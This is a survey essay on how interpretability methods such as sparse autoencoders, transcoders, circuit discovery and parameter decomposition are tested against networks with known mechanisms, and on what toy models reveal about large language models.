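An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain. A transcoder is similar in form, but it reads a layer's input and predicts its output, so it describes what the layer computes. It is a student in the original sense, with the layer as its teacher. In *Circuit Tracing*, researchers at Anthropic use transcoders to build a "replacement model", in which more interpretable components stand in for parts of a language model. They then trace computations through the replacement model. These traces are informative about the language model only if the two models share a mechanism.

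Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from the same company, tested this on a layer with a known mechanism. The layer computes the absolute value of each input with two ReLU neurons:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

On random sparse inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical, with $x_1 = x_2 = x_3 = 1$ and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder developed a latent that activated for this repeated input and produced the whole output for it, although the original layer has no special mechanism for it. The sparsity penalty favours this memorisation because the new latent replaces three active neurons with one.

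The two computations give the same output on the repeated input but respond differently to small changes in it. Suppose the new latent equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and adds its value to each of the first three outputs, while the transcoder's other latents stay at zero. On the repeated input, the layer and the transcoder both output 1, 1 and 1. If $x_1$ rises to 1.1, the layer outputs 1.1, 1 and 1, but the transcoder outputs 1.1, 1.1 and 1.1.

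Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the layer's and the transcoder's Jacobians, the tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The memorising latent disappeared, but some other latents remained slightly distorted. The penalty may be harder to use on language models. Olah expects superposition to add clutter to their Jacobians that a transcoder shouldn't copy, and a transcoder can also satisfy the penalty with latents that have steep slopes but are barely active.

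Language models probably do memorise some of the text they see repeatedly, and a transcoder should then have latents for it. Olah could call the latent a mistake only because he knew the layer's mechanism. Researchers who find a similar latent in a replacement model need other evidence to tell whether the original model memorised the text.

### Do planted features assume the answer?

All the SAE tests above build activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, which is the structure SAEs are designed for. Whether language models have this structure is an open question, so critics can object that success on planted features shows only that a method works when its assumptions hold.

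Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and draw their conclusions from the failures instead. When an SAE does badly on a language model, the reason may be that the model's features aren't simple directions. Planted features are simple directions, so when an SAE does badly on them, the SAE or its training must be at fault. They add that a method that fails under these ideal conditions is unlikely to work on a real model.

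This last step is sound only if the planted problem is no harder than the real one in other respects, and the sanity check may well be harder. Its directions are so crowded that each has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbour, ignoring sign. In SynthSAEBench the similarity is about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, but they consider correlations between features, not this crowding. SynthSAEBench's more moderate failures are therefore better evidence about language models. Even for SynthSAEBench, though, nobody knows the right number of features or how strongly they should be correlated.

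Researchers can also test the assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed "atomic" features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) worked out what SAEs should find if this assumption holds. With suitable sparsity, an SAE too small to learn every atomic feature should learn the most common ones, and larger SAEs should keep these and add rarer ones. Many researchers expected the opposite, because broad features in small SAEs often split into narrower ones in larger SAEs.

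Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. With principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity, the overlap was usually zero and never more than 15%. Some broad features became harder to find as the SAEs grew and then returned in the largest ones, as the theory predicts.

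These results make the assumption more credible, at least for embedding models, but SAEs could learn similar directions even if the model had no atomic features, because they are all trained to find sparse sums and different collections of text share many common patterns. A generator could help test this explanation too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest planting other structures, such as features that lie along curved surfaces, and comparing how SAEs behave on them and on language models. If SAEs of different sizes agreed just as often on activations generated from these structures, the agreement that Peng and colleagues found would be little evidence that atomic features exist.

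## Testing circuit and weight decompositions on known mechanisms

Researchers need a whole network with a known mechanism to test whether a method finds the circuit that computes one variable from another, or the weights responsible for each step. Planted features can only show whether the method finds the variables a network uses. To get a network with a known mechanism, researchers either write the weights themselves or train the network under constraints that assign each part a function.

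### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) compiles short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things attention layers and neurons can do. One program, frac_prevs, computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input x, a, c, x, the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

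The program marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks over all positions up to the current one. In the compiled transformer, only one MLP (a layer of ordinary neurons) and one attention head are active. The MLP computes the marks and writes them into a dimension of the residual stream reserved for them. The attention head, in the next layer, averages the marks by giving equal weight to every position so far, and writes the result into another reserved dimension.

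A circuit-finding method should pick out that MLP and that head. But compiled transformers are very different from trained networks. *InterpBench* points out that most weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. A method could succeed on such a network just by looking for the few parts that aren't zero.

### Training a network to follow a program

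*InterpBench* uses the same programs but sets the weights by gradient descent. The compiled transformer is the teacher, and the student is a new transformer with up to four attention heads per layer. The experimenters decide in advance which part of the student should do which computation. For frac_prevs, the student's first MLP would compute the marks, and a randomly chosen head in the second layer would average them.

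Matching the teacher's outputs wouldn't enforce these roles, so the training also uses interchange interventions. An interchange intervention runs a network on one input but replaces the activations of one part with those from another input. Suppose the first input is x, a, c, x, with marks 1, 0, 0, 1, and the second is a, x, a, a, with marks 0, 1, 0, 0. Replacing the first input's marks with the second's changes the teacher's last output from 1/2 to 1/4. The student's last output must also change to 1/4 when its first MLP's activations come from the second input. The student can pass this test on many pairs of inputs only if its first MLP carries the marks and later parts use them.

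The original version of this training, by Geiger and colleagues (2022), intervened only on parts with an assigned role. *InterpBench* explains why this isn't enough, using a three-node network with the target $3x + 2$. Suppose only node A has an assigned role, the nodes compute $A = 3x + 2$, $B = x$ and $C = -x$, and the output is their sum. The network outputs 5 for $x = 1$ and 14 for $x = 4$. Moving A's value from the second run into the first gives $14 + 1 - 1 = 14$, which is correct. Moving B's value gives $5 + 4 - 1 = 8$ instead of 5, although B should have no effect. The strict version of the training therefore adds a penalty whenever a swap in an unassigned part changes the output.

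The collection has 86 strictly trained transformers. Eighty-five follow compiled programs, and one follows a simplified version of GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification. In that task, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". The 16 main models passed every interchange test on the validation data, for both assigned and unassigned parts. In models trained without the strictness penalty, parts outside the intended circuit often affected the output.

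Strict training produces more natural weights because it fixes what information each part of the network must pass on, but not how. Gradient descent can therefore spread a computation over many small weights, as in ordinary training. For the frac_prevs task, the weights in one MLP matrix had almost the same distribution as in a normally trained transformer.

The circuits may still not be exact. Unassigned parts had little effect when the researchers swapped their activations or replaced them with averages, but some had an effect when the researchers set them to zero. An unassigned part can supply a constant that later parts rely on, and the strictness penalty doesn't detect this because swapping a constant for itself changes nothing. But many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test, since it can push a network into states it doesn't normally enter.

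### How circuit-discovery methods scored

*InterpBench* compared five methods on the 16 main models. Each method ranked the network's connections, and the researchers scored each ranking by the chance that a true connection ranked above a false one.

| Method | How it judges connections | Compared with ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Replaces the signal on each connection and measures the change in output | – |
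| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates that change from gradients at several points between two inputs | No significant difference |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | Learns which connections it can switch off | Somewhat worse |
| Subnetwork probing on whole parts | Learns which heads and MLPs it can switch off | Clearly worse |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates the change from a single gradient | Poor |

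An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good. On *InterpBench*, a randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen score for subnetwork probing applied to whole components about 74% of the time. The known circuits in *InterpBench* gave a clearer result than the ones worked out by hand, which may be incomplete.

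The benchmark itself could account for part of the ranking. The strictly trained models had unusually small gradients, possibly because the researchers had trained them to perfect scores, and small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Each model also performs only one simple task, whereas circuits in a language model share parts with many other circuits.

### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

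In an ordinary language model, researchers can't compare a proposed circuit with the true one. They usually measure its faithfulness, which is how well the model's outputs survive when they replace every signal outside the circuit. For a circuit $S$ in a model $M$, a common score is

$$F(S) = -\left\langle D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right\rangle ,$$

where $p_M$ and $p_S$ are the output probabilities of the whole model and the circuit, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. The replacement signals may come from another prompt (resampling), from an average over many prompts, or simply be zero.

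In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues asked whether this faithfulness score picks the better of two circuits of equal size. They called a circuit better if it more often gave the same answer as the whole model on 100 new prompts, except in one task, where they counted correct answers instead. They always measured this agreement with signals resampled from other prompts. They counted a misranking when the circuit with lower agreement had the higher faithfulness score. They tested ten *InterpBench* models and four tasks with published circuits in pretrained language models.

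The first experiment used random edits of the known or published circuits instead of circuits found by discovery methods. Each edit replaced between one component and 75% of the circuit with the same number of other components. Misranking occurred in all 14 tasks. With resampling, it affected 4.4–7.8% of pairs of edited circuits in the pretrained models and 0.7–16.3% in the *InterpBench* models. In some cases, a worse circuit scored higher than the known mechanism.

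Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods, each with 30 random seeds per task, and compared circuits of equal size found by the same method:

| Replacement signals | Pairs misranked, pretrained models | Pairs misranked, *InterpBench* models |
|---|---|---|
| From another prompt | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average over prompts | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 28.9% |

With resampling in the pretrained models, the rate ranged from 13.2% for subnetwork probing on connections to 24.4% for attribution patching with integrated gradients. Two other common faithfulness scores had similar rates, so switching to them doesn't solve the problem.

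Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to context distortion. The parts of a circuit receive inputs from outside it, and replacing those inputs can change what the parts compute. For example, suppose a neuron in the circuit computes $\max(0, a + b)$, where $b$ comes from outside and is nearly always $-1$. Setting $b$ to zero makes the neuron active for every positive $a$, when it is normally active only for $a$ above one. A circuit that contains this neuron may then look worse than one that leaves it out.

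To test the explanation, they selected 100 misrankings that persisted on new prompts and restored some of the original signals without changing the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the signal groups was enough, often just the missing inputs to one component. The search tried up to 50 sets per case, so the results show that the replaced signals can account for a misranking, but not that they are the only cause.

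The results for zero and average signals are the strongest evidence for context distortion, because in those tests only the replacement signals differ between conditions. With resampling, the faithfulness score and the measure of agreement both come from circuits that use resampled signals. The two can also disagree because the faithfulness score uses all the output probabilities, while agreement uses only the top answer. These errors usually had little effect. For circuits from discovery methods, following the wrong ranking reduced agreement by an average of one or two percentage points in the pretrained models, and with 100 test prompts, a single prompt can account for a one-point gap.

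Losses were much larger when the replacement values were zeros. In one *InterpBench* task, an edited circuit scored higher than the known one in 72% of comparisons, and the higher-scoring circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average. Researchers can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong circuit by comparing circuits under several kinds of replacement.

The study also shows that a published circuit can be far from ground truth. The circuit for completing Python documentation gave the model's answer only 34% of the time under resampling, and several discovery methods found circuits of the same size that did better. All ten *InterpBench* circuits scored above 97%.

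### Splitting the weights into components

Circuit discovery works with the parts that an architecture happens to have, such as heads and MLPs. A mechanism may use fractions of several parts, and one part may serve many mechanisms. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed splitting the weights themselves. Their method treats all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and looks for components that add up to it:

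$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C .$$

Infinitely many sets of components have the right sum, so the method also favors sets that need as few components as possible for any one input and whose components are simple, meaning that their matrices have low rank.

For example, Elhage and colleagues' toy network stores five features in two dimensions, and each column of its weight matrix $W$ is the direction of one feature. If only feature 3 is active, the network multiplies column 3 by the feature's strength, and deleting the other four columns barely changes the output. So the natural components are five matrices, each containing one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere.

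Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the 2025 method, uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input, then trains the $k$ most important components to reproduce the network's output without the rest. On the toy network, the components pointed almost exactly along the true columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but they were about 11% too short. APD also required a lot of computation, because each component was as large as the whole network. It worked only for a narrow range of settings, and the researcher had to choose $k$ in advance.

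Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these steps with random tests. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. A small network predicts each piece's importance $g$ for the current input, between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with $g = 1$ always stays intact, while one with $g = 0$ may shrink by any amount. Training penalises high values of $g$, but it also penalises changes in the network's output. The cheapest solution is to predict high importance only for pieces that the network can't do without on that input.

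On the same toy network, SPD matched the directions to three decimal places and the lengths to within about 1%. It also handled a version with an extra matrix in the middle that passed its two inputs through unchanged. SPD found five pieces for the features and two for the extra matrix, though it had 20 available for each. APD failed on this version.

However, the networks learned their weights through ordinary training, and nobody built these components in by hand. Braun and colleagues argued that the columns were the mechanism because they met the method's own criteria. That argument is convincing for a network this small. The next test was harder because the researchers didn't know what the right answer should look like.

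### The compressed-computation network

Braun and colleagues wanted a network that performs more computations than it has neurons, as they suspect language models do. They trained one with 50 ReLU neurons on 100 inputs to produce

$$y_i = x_i + \max(0, x_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 100 .$$

Each input is usually zero and otherwise lies between $-1$ and $1$. A fixed random matrix gives each input its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and the transpose of that matrix maps the stream back to the outputs. A skip connection carries $x_i$ straight to the output, so the neurons should only have to compute the 100 ReLUs.

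An obvious solution gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50. The average of $\max(0, x_i)^2$ over active inputs is $1/6$, so ignoring half the inputs gives a loss of $1/12$, or about 0.083, per active input. The trained network had a loss of about 0.06. It used several neurons for each input and treated all 100 inputs much alike, so it seemed to share its neurons among 100 computations.

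APD and SPD both found one component for each of the 100 inputs in the weights that lead into the neurons, and each component connected to the same neurons that the original network used for that input. But APD divided the weights that lead out of the neurons into 100 components, roughly one per input, while SPD divided them into 50 pieces that were all active together whichever input was present, which amounts to a single component containing the whole matrix.

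| | Weights into the neurons | Weights out of the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| APD | 100 components, one per input | About 100 components, roughly one per input |
| SPD | 100 components, one per input | One component of rank 50 |

A good reason to prefer SPD's answer is that the output weights cannot be split exactly by input. A component for input $i$ should be unnecessary when some other input is active, so it must not respond to the activity that any of the other 99 inputs produces. The 1,000-dimensional residual stream has enough dimensions for this, but the 50 neurons have only 50 dimensions of activity. The other inputs' 99 activity patterns will generally span all 50, so no direction is orthogonal to every pattern. An approximate split may still be possible if one tolerates some interference.

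Bushnaq and colleagues also concluded that APD was wrong and blamed a poor choice of $k$. But SPD's answer also depends on a setting, the strength of its penalty on importance. When they made the penalty too strong, SPD split the output weights into about 100 pieces, close to APD's answer. They rejected that result because the importance values shrank and the pieces reproduced the network less accurately. These are sensible reasons, but they come from SPD's own training objectives. The researchers had started out unsure which answer was right, and knowing the formula for $y_i$ didn't help them decide.

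A more basic problem then emerged with the network. The 100 input directions are random, so they aren't exactly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, the typical dot product between two of them is about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. The skip connection therefore adds a little of every active input to every output. To produce the right answer, the neurons have to compute

$$\max(0, x_i) + \sum_{j} M_{ij}\, x_j ,$$

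where the matrix $M$ cancels the leakage. The network's designers had defined a task with 100 separate ReLUs, but the neurons were learning a different one.

According to *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), the network's advantage over the obvious solution depended on this extra term. The advantage grew with the size of $M$, up to a point, and vanished when the researchers removed $M$. The neurons' weights lay mostly in the directions associated with the 50 largest eigenvalues of $M$. When the researchers moved a trained network to the clean task, its error immediately rose to the level of the obvious solution or higher. They haven't worked out the full mechanism, but there is strong evidence that the network does not do what its designers intended.

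Researchers can know the target function without knowing how a trained network computes it. The researchers here knew the formula for the labels, the architecture and every trained weight, but still disagreed about how the output weights divide into components and whether the network computed 100 ReLUs in any useful sense. With Tracr, the mechanism is known because the compiler built it into the weights. With strict training, it is known as far as the interventions can verify it.

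The loss function also mattered. Under squared error, an error of 1 on one output adds as much to the loss as errors of 0.5 on four outputs. Under the fourth power of the error, the four smaller errors add only a quarter as much as the single large one, which favors networks that handle every input moderately well. Networks trained with this loss and without the skip connection do share their neurons among all 100 inputs. Each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and this description reproduces most of the network's performance. Such a network could serve as the test that the original was meant to provide.

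Other small networks also work differently from what researchers expect. Theorists have designed sparse circuits to compute the logical AND of many pairs of inputs, but *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a dense circuit in a trained network. In *Computation in Superposition*, researchers built a network by hand to recognise valid pairs of first and last names, then trained another on the same task and found that it only partly used the hand-built mechanism.

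*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) used the original compressed-computation network to test a less compute-intensive method that decomposes only the weights needed for chosen inputs. A catch-all component holds the rest. On the chosen inputs, the method switches this component off to try to damage the output, so the small components have to produce the output without it. On all other inputs, the catch-all component stays on.

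With three of the 100 inputs as the target, the method found exactly three components in the weights leading into the neurons. It took about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 for a full decomposition. The result is good evidence that the targeted method agrees with the full one. The doubts about the network barely weaken this evidence, because it doesn't depend on the disputed output weights. Vigouroux and Sharkey then applied the method to small language models.

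### Guessing a secret labelling rule

In all these tests, the researchers knew the target from the start, which could influence what they looked for. In 2023, Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, published two trained networks but kept their labelling rules secret. He challenged others to recover each rule from the network and explain how the network worked. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn fully solved the first challenge and partly solved the second.

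The first network sorted MNIST digits into two classes. Casper later revealed in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that the labels depended on each image's distance from one picture of a "1", calculated by adding up the differences over all pixels. Images at a small or large distance belonged to one class and those in between to the other. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that some neurons detected the picture and others its negative, and that the network put an image in the class for small or large distances when either group was strongly active.

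They expressed the rule as a dot product between the image and the picture, after subtracting $\tfrac{1}{2}$ from every pixel of the picture. This is nearly the same as the original rule. If a pixel of the picture is $c = 0$ or $c = 1$ and the image's pixel is $x$, the difference $|x - c|$ equals $c - 2x(c - \tfrac{1}{2})$. The sum of these differences over all pixels is a constant minus twice the dot product.

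Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, with one reservation. The challenge included the picture as a hint, and another participant had used it to find the rule by experimenting with the network's inputs and outputs, without looking inside.

The second network was a one-layer transformer that received two whole numbers, $x$ and $y$, from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1. The secret rule built up a score $z$:

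1. Start at 0. Add 3 if $x^2 < 200\sqrt{y}$, and subtract 2 if $y^2 < 600\sqrt{x}$.
2. Round $x^{1.5}$ down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to $z$.
3. If $y < 133 - x$ and $z < -3$, add 5.5.
4. Answer 0 if $z$ is negative and 1 otherwise.

The network gave the right answer for 98.6% of the 12,769 possible pairs. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained most of its behaviour without finding the rule. They froze the attention weights at their average values, and 92.9% of the answers stayed the same. With attention frozen, the embeddings determined two numbers for each pair, and the network answered 1 when both exceeded their thresholds. To test this explanation, they randomly swapped activations wherever it implied that swapping shouldn't matter, and the network kept about 94% of its performance. They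 argued that the rule couldn't be found in the weights because the network had never learned it, and had instead largely memorised the pattern of labels and interpolated the rest.

Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk." He argued that this network interpolated between nearby examples, and that networks in general may do the same rather than contain the neat algorithms that some researchers hope to extract and learn from. He therefore expected little progress from attempts to understand larger models thoroughly. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't consider the missing rule a failure, since they had set out to understand the network and had mostly done so.

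*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2* disputes the claim that the network has no coherent algorithm. For any fixed $x$, the correct answers change at most twice as $y$ increases, so a short list of crossover points describes them completely. On this account, the network uses $x$ to select a pattern and then estimates the crossover points, with some neurons pushing the output toward 1 or 0 at low values of $y$ and others doing so at high values. Four hand-selected neurons, out of the network's 1,024, reproduced 98.7% of its answers.

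The rival account also gives attention a role, whereas Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had regarded it as mostly noise. With every attention head frozen, 92.9% of the answers stayed the same. Leaving one head free raised this to 97.1%, and leaving two free raised it to 98.9%. These results are a direct reason to doubt that attention is unimportant. The evidence for the whole algorithm is weaker, because it relies mainly on patterns in selected neurons and has not been independently tested. The two accounts may also be partly compatible, since a network could use a coherent procedure for each value of $x$ and still find the crossover points by interpolation.

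Nobody could have recovered the rule exactly as Casper wrote it, even from a network that labeled every input correctly. Before step 3, $z$ is always a whole number, so adding 5.2 instead of 5.5 would leave every label unchanged. At most, a solver could find some short rule that gives the same labels. A transformer later built by hand reproduced every label, so a transformer can represent such a rule. The trained network had learned only an approximation, so even a complete explanation of it would not have contained the rule. The challenge is therefore better evidence about what this network learned than about the limits of interpretability, and one small network is weak evidence for a conclusion about networks in general.

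Researchers could settle such disputes more easily if they agreed on what counts as an explanation. In *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes a numerical standard. An explanation of a trained network should provide an estimate of the network's loss, derived from its structure. Researchers can then compare the estimate's accuracy with that of running the network on random inputs for the same amount of computation. The networks in *AlgZoo* have fewer than 1,500 parameters each. ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand networks with up to 32 parameters, but they do not yet understand the next one they studied closely, which has 432.

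## What carries over to large trained models

Large language models have billions of parameters, far more than the *AlgZoo* networks, and they break nearly every assumption that makes a teacher-student model solvable. How much this matters depends on the kind of conclusion. A solvable model can give a number, such as the length of a plateau, or a trend, such as a final error that grows with the number of spare neurons. It can also show that a phenomenon exists, or refute a general claim with a counterexample. As assumptions fail, the numbers usually stop holding first and the refutations last.

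### What each assumption costs

Most of the calculations assume a realisable target, meaning one that the student can reproduce exactly. Nobody has a network that exactly reproduces the distribution of human text, or knows the lowest loss that a language model could reach. The theorems showing that every teacher neuron appears somewhere in the student apply only at zero error, so they can't establish that a language model contains any particular component. A weaker trend may still hold above zero error, since the widest student of the Gemma layer didn't reach zero error but matched most of the layer's neurons.

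Simple inputs mainly affect the quantitative results. When the inputs are independent Gaussian variables, only the labels distinguish one direction from another, which is why a student may need about $N^2$ examples to find the hidden direction. Text has strong correlations, and a model's activations vary far more along some directions than others, so a hidden direction could be much easier or harder to find. Gaussian equivalence justifies carrying over some predictions of the error, but not the example counts in general.

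A network with one hidden layer can't build features out of other features, so it can't reproduce some phenomena seen in deeper networks. Depth also brings choices that don't arise in shallow networks. Simon and colleagues describe two ways to take a deep residual network, in which each layer adds to a running total, to infinite depth. If each layer's contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/depth, the activations change smoothly from layer to layer. If it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\text{depth}}$, they drift like a random walk. Transformers trained under the two rules reach qualitatively different solutions, and theorists don't yet know which limit is better to study.

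Whether a phenomenon occurs can depend on the optimiser. Engineers train language models with adaptive methods such as Adam and Muon, and Simon and colleagues list why these methods succeed as an open problem. In Inoue, Park and Okada's calculations, natural gradient descent, which also rescales its steps, removed the plateau at low learning rates. A long plateau under plain gradient descent is therefore weak evidence that a language model goes through one.

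The most serious loss is the last assumption, that the target divides into separate components. The experimenter builds the teacher as a sum of neurons, so one can check whether the student found them. A language model's computation may not divide this way, in which case a recovery score would have nothing to measure. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) concede that one must accept, as a philosophical premise, that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

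### Why a counterexample needs less realism

A theory must include everything that affects the duration of a plateau to predict how long a language model will stay on it. But a single network with low error and the wrong mechanism, such as the two-neuron student on its plateau, is enough to refute the claim that low error implies the right mechanism.

A counterexample refutes a claim only if the claim covers it. The two-neuron student would not contradict the narrower claim that low error implies the right mechanism only in large models trained on text, but anyone making that claim would need to explain why size or text makes the difference. We also can't tell from one counterexample how often a model with low error has the wrong mechanism in practice.

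*Not playing around*, an essay in The Transmitter on toy models in neuroscience, argues, like Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, that a method that fails in a toy model is unlikely to work at scale. In the essay's example, researchers used a network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one neuron or connection at a time gives an inaccurate picture of how a network works. They developed a method for silencing combinations of parts instead, and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters.

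This inference is safest when the large model also has whatever caused the failure. One such cause is redundant parts that compensate for each other, which large models surely have. The essay also accepts that some phenomena appear only at scale, such as the progression from edges to shapes to objects through the layers of a vision network.

### The case for solvable models

Simon and colleagues compare solvable networks to the hydrogen atom and the harmonic oscillator, which give physicists intuition about more complicated systems. On this view, a solvable network is useful because it reveals phenomena and mechanisms to look for in realistic ones. They call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics" and think it should be explicit about where it breaks down. Complexity is the obstacle, but they are optimistic partly because researchers know the update rule and can record every weight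 and activation during training.

The comparison with hydrogen has limits. Heavier atoms obey the same basic equation as hydrogen, and physicists know which interactions make them harder to solve. A small network can follow the same update rule as a large one, but that rule also depends on the data, and nobody has an equation for text. Simon and colleagues include a theory of natural data among their ten open directions. They also warn that the most convenient models can be misleading. Lazy networks are easy to solve, but they can't learn features, so they often lead to overestimates of how many examples a network needs.

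They expect theory and interpretability to help each other, as physics and biology do. Theorists could work out when interpretability researchers are right to assume that features are directions, that mechanisms occupy particular parts of a network, that few of these mechanisms are active at once, and that complex computations combine simpler ones. Interpretability researchers, in turn, find phenomena for theorists to explain. For example, they discovered induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, and this has already led theorists to develop several models.

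The clearest case of theory reaching practice concerns the learning rate, and a toy calculation shows the idea. Take a linear network with $n$ hidden neurons and weights of ordinary size,

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, (w_i \cdot x).$$

A gradient step changes $w_i$ by $-\eta \Delta v_i x / n$, where $\Delta$ is the error. At a fixed learning rate, each neuron therefore moves less as the network gets wider. Setting $\eta = \eta_0 n$ cancels the factor of $1/n$. Each weight vector then changes by $-\eta_0 \Delta v_i x$, and the output changes by

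$$-\eta_0\, \Delta\, \lVert x \rVert^2\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^2 ,$$

which stays about the same at any width. Dividing the output by $\sqrt{n}$ instead would make training lazy, as described earlier.

The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, extends such rules to every layer of a deep network. In a test on transformers, the best learning rate fell as the network got wider under the standard rules but stayed nearly constant under μP. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one. But the theory describes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

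### The critics' objections

Some AI safety researchers were unconvinced. One critic recommended the paper as a survey but thought it offered weak evidence for the claim in its title. In the critic's view, the theory had mostly explained phenomena that experimenters already knew about, and engineers working on language models had found little use for it. The critic counted μP as an exception, but said its rules could also be found by experiment or with a toy calculation. The critic also objected that learning mechanics wouldn't identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so it couldn't be used to audit that network.

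Simon and colleagues anticipated part of this. They expect a theory of whole language models to take a long time, but argue that theories of small parts of these models are already useful, for example in designing optimisers and tracing a model's outputs back to its training data. They leave the question of what a model's features mean to interpretability researchers, who would build on the theory.

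A sharper dispute was over whether the mathematics had been necessary. The critic pointed out that the toy model of superposition used far less of it than μP's theory and had arguably been more productive, since at least one leading AI company uses methods derived from the sparse autoencoder in production. A defender responded that if sophisticated theory is hard to apply to frontier models, what is missing may be a theory of data, because a network can generalise only if its training data and the new task share some structure. The critic replied that generalisation depends just as much on the learner, since a rock can't generalise from any data. Experiments in 2016 had also shown that ordinary networks can memorise random labels, which ruled out explanations of generalisation that ignore the data.

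Another defender compared the field to physics before the Second World War, when no theory fully explained the sun but physicists were on the right track. The critic thought this too generous, because by the 1930s physicists knew what the sun was made of and had a good idea where its energy came from. Deep learning theory has statistical laws but no comparable account of what makes trained networks capable. The critic later became somewhat more positive after reading how studies of signals in very wide random networks led step by step to μP. That line of work had made predictions that experiments confirmed.

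How much mathematics is necessary seems to depend on the conclusion. Elhage and colleagues needed only a short calculation to show that storing two features in one dimension can be worthwhile, because they only had to show that this is possible. The toy calculation above is likewise enough for someone who only wants a workable rule for the learning rate. The longer theory is needed to show that every rule for scaling with width leads to either lazy training or feature learning, unless training stalls or diverges.

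### From toy superposition to sparse autoencoders

The critic's favourite example is also the best-known case of a toy model leading to a tool for large models, the sparse autoencoder. Greenspan and colleagues describe a sequence worth repeating: researchers formed a hypothesis about how networks represent features, tested it in a toy network, and then built the practical tool. Researchers have since used sparse autoencoders and related methods to find many interpretable features and circuits in language models.

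The toy model showed that superposition can occur and that sparsity makes it worthwhile. This gave researchers a good reason to look for superposed features in language models, but it didn't guarantee that there would be one correct list of them. The experimenter sets the number of features in the toy model, whereas a researcher studying a language model has to choose the size of the autoencoder, and larger autoencoders tend to divide features further. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

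Bushnaq and colleagues measured the same problem in transcoders. When they increased the number of latents from about 4,000 to 32,000, the number in use grew almost in proportion, and a geometric comparison indicated that old features were splitting. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) also raises the difficulty that the arrangement of the learned directions often remains unexplained. It is one of several papers that analyze the weights instead for this reason.

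Features in the basic toy model have no hierarchy, so it could not have shown that a broad feature can divide into narrower ones. Greenspan and colleagues propose a successor trained on synthetic data with a known hierarchy. They borrow from renormalisation, which physicists use to describe a system at a coarser scale while accounting for the effect of the discarded detail. Ideally, someone interpreting a network with such a tool could state a limit on how much any change to the neglected features can alter a chosen output.

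They list ways this could fail. The tool might group features along the wrong scale, stop at the wrong level of detail or misjudge which features matter to the output. A feature might also seem to fade at coarser scales yet still have a large effect on behaviour. Researchers could tell these failures apart if the hierarchy were known. So far this is a research plan, with no results from the proposed model or tool.

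### A language model with known neurons

One can make a language model easier to check instead of making toy data more realistic. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer transformer on short children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active pass on a signal at any position. Each MLP layer's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, which is the structure that sparse autoencoders are meant to recover.

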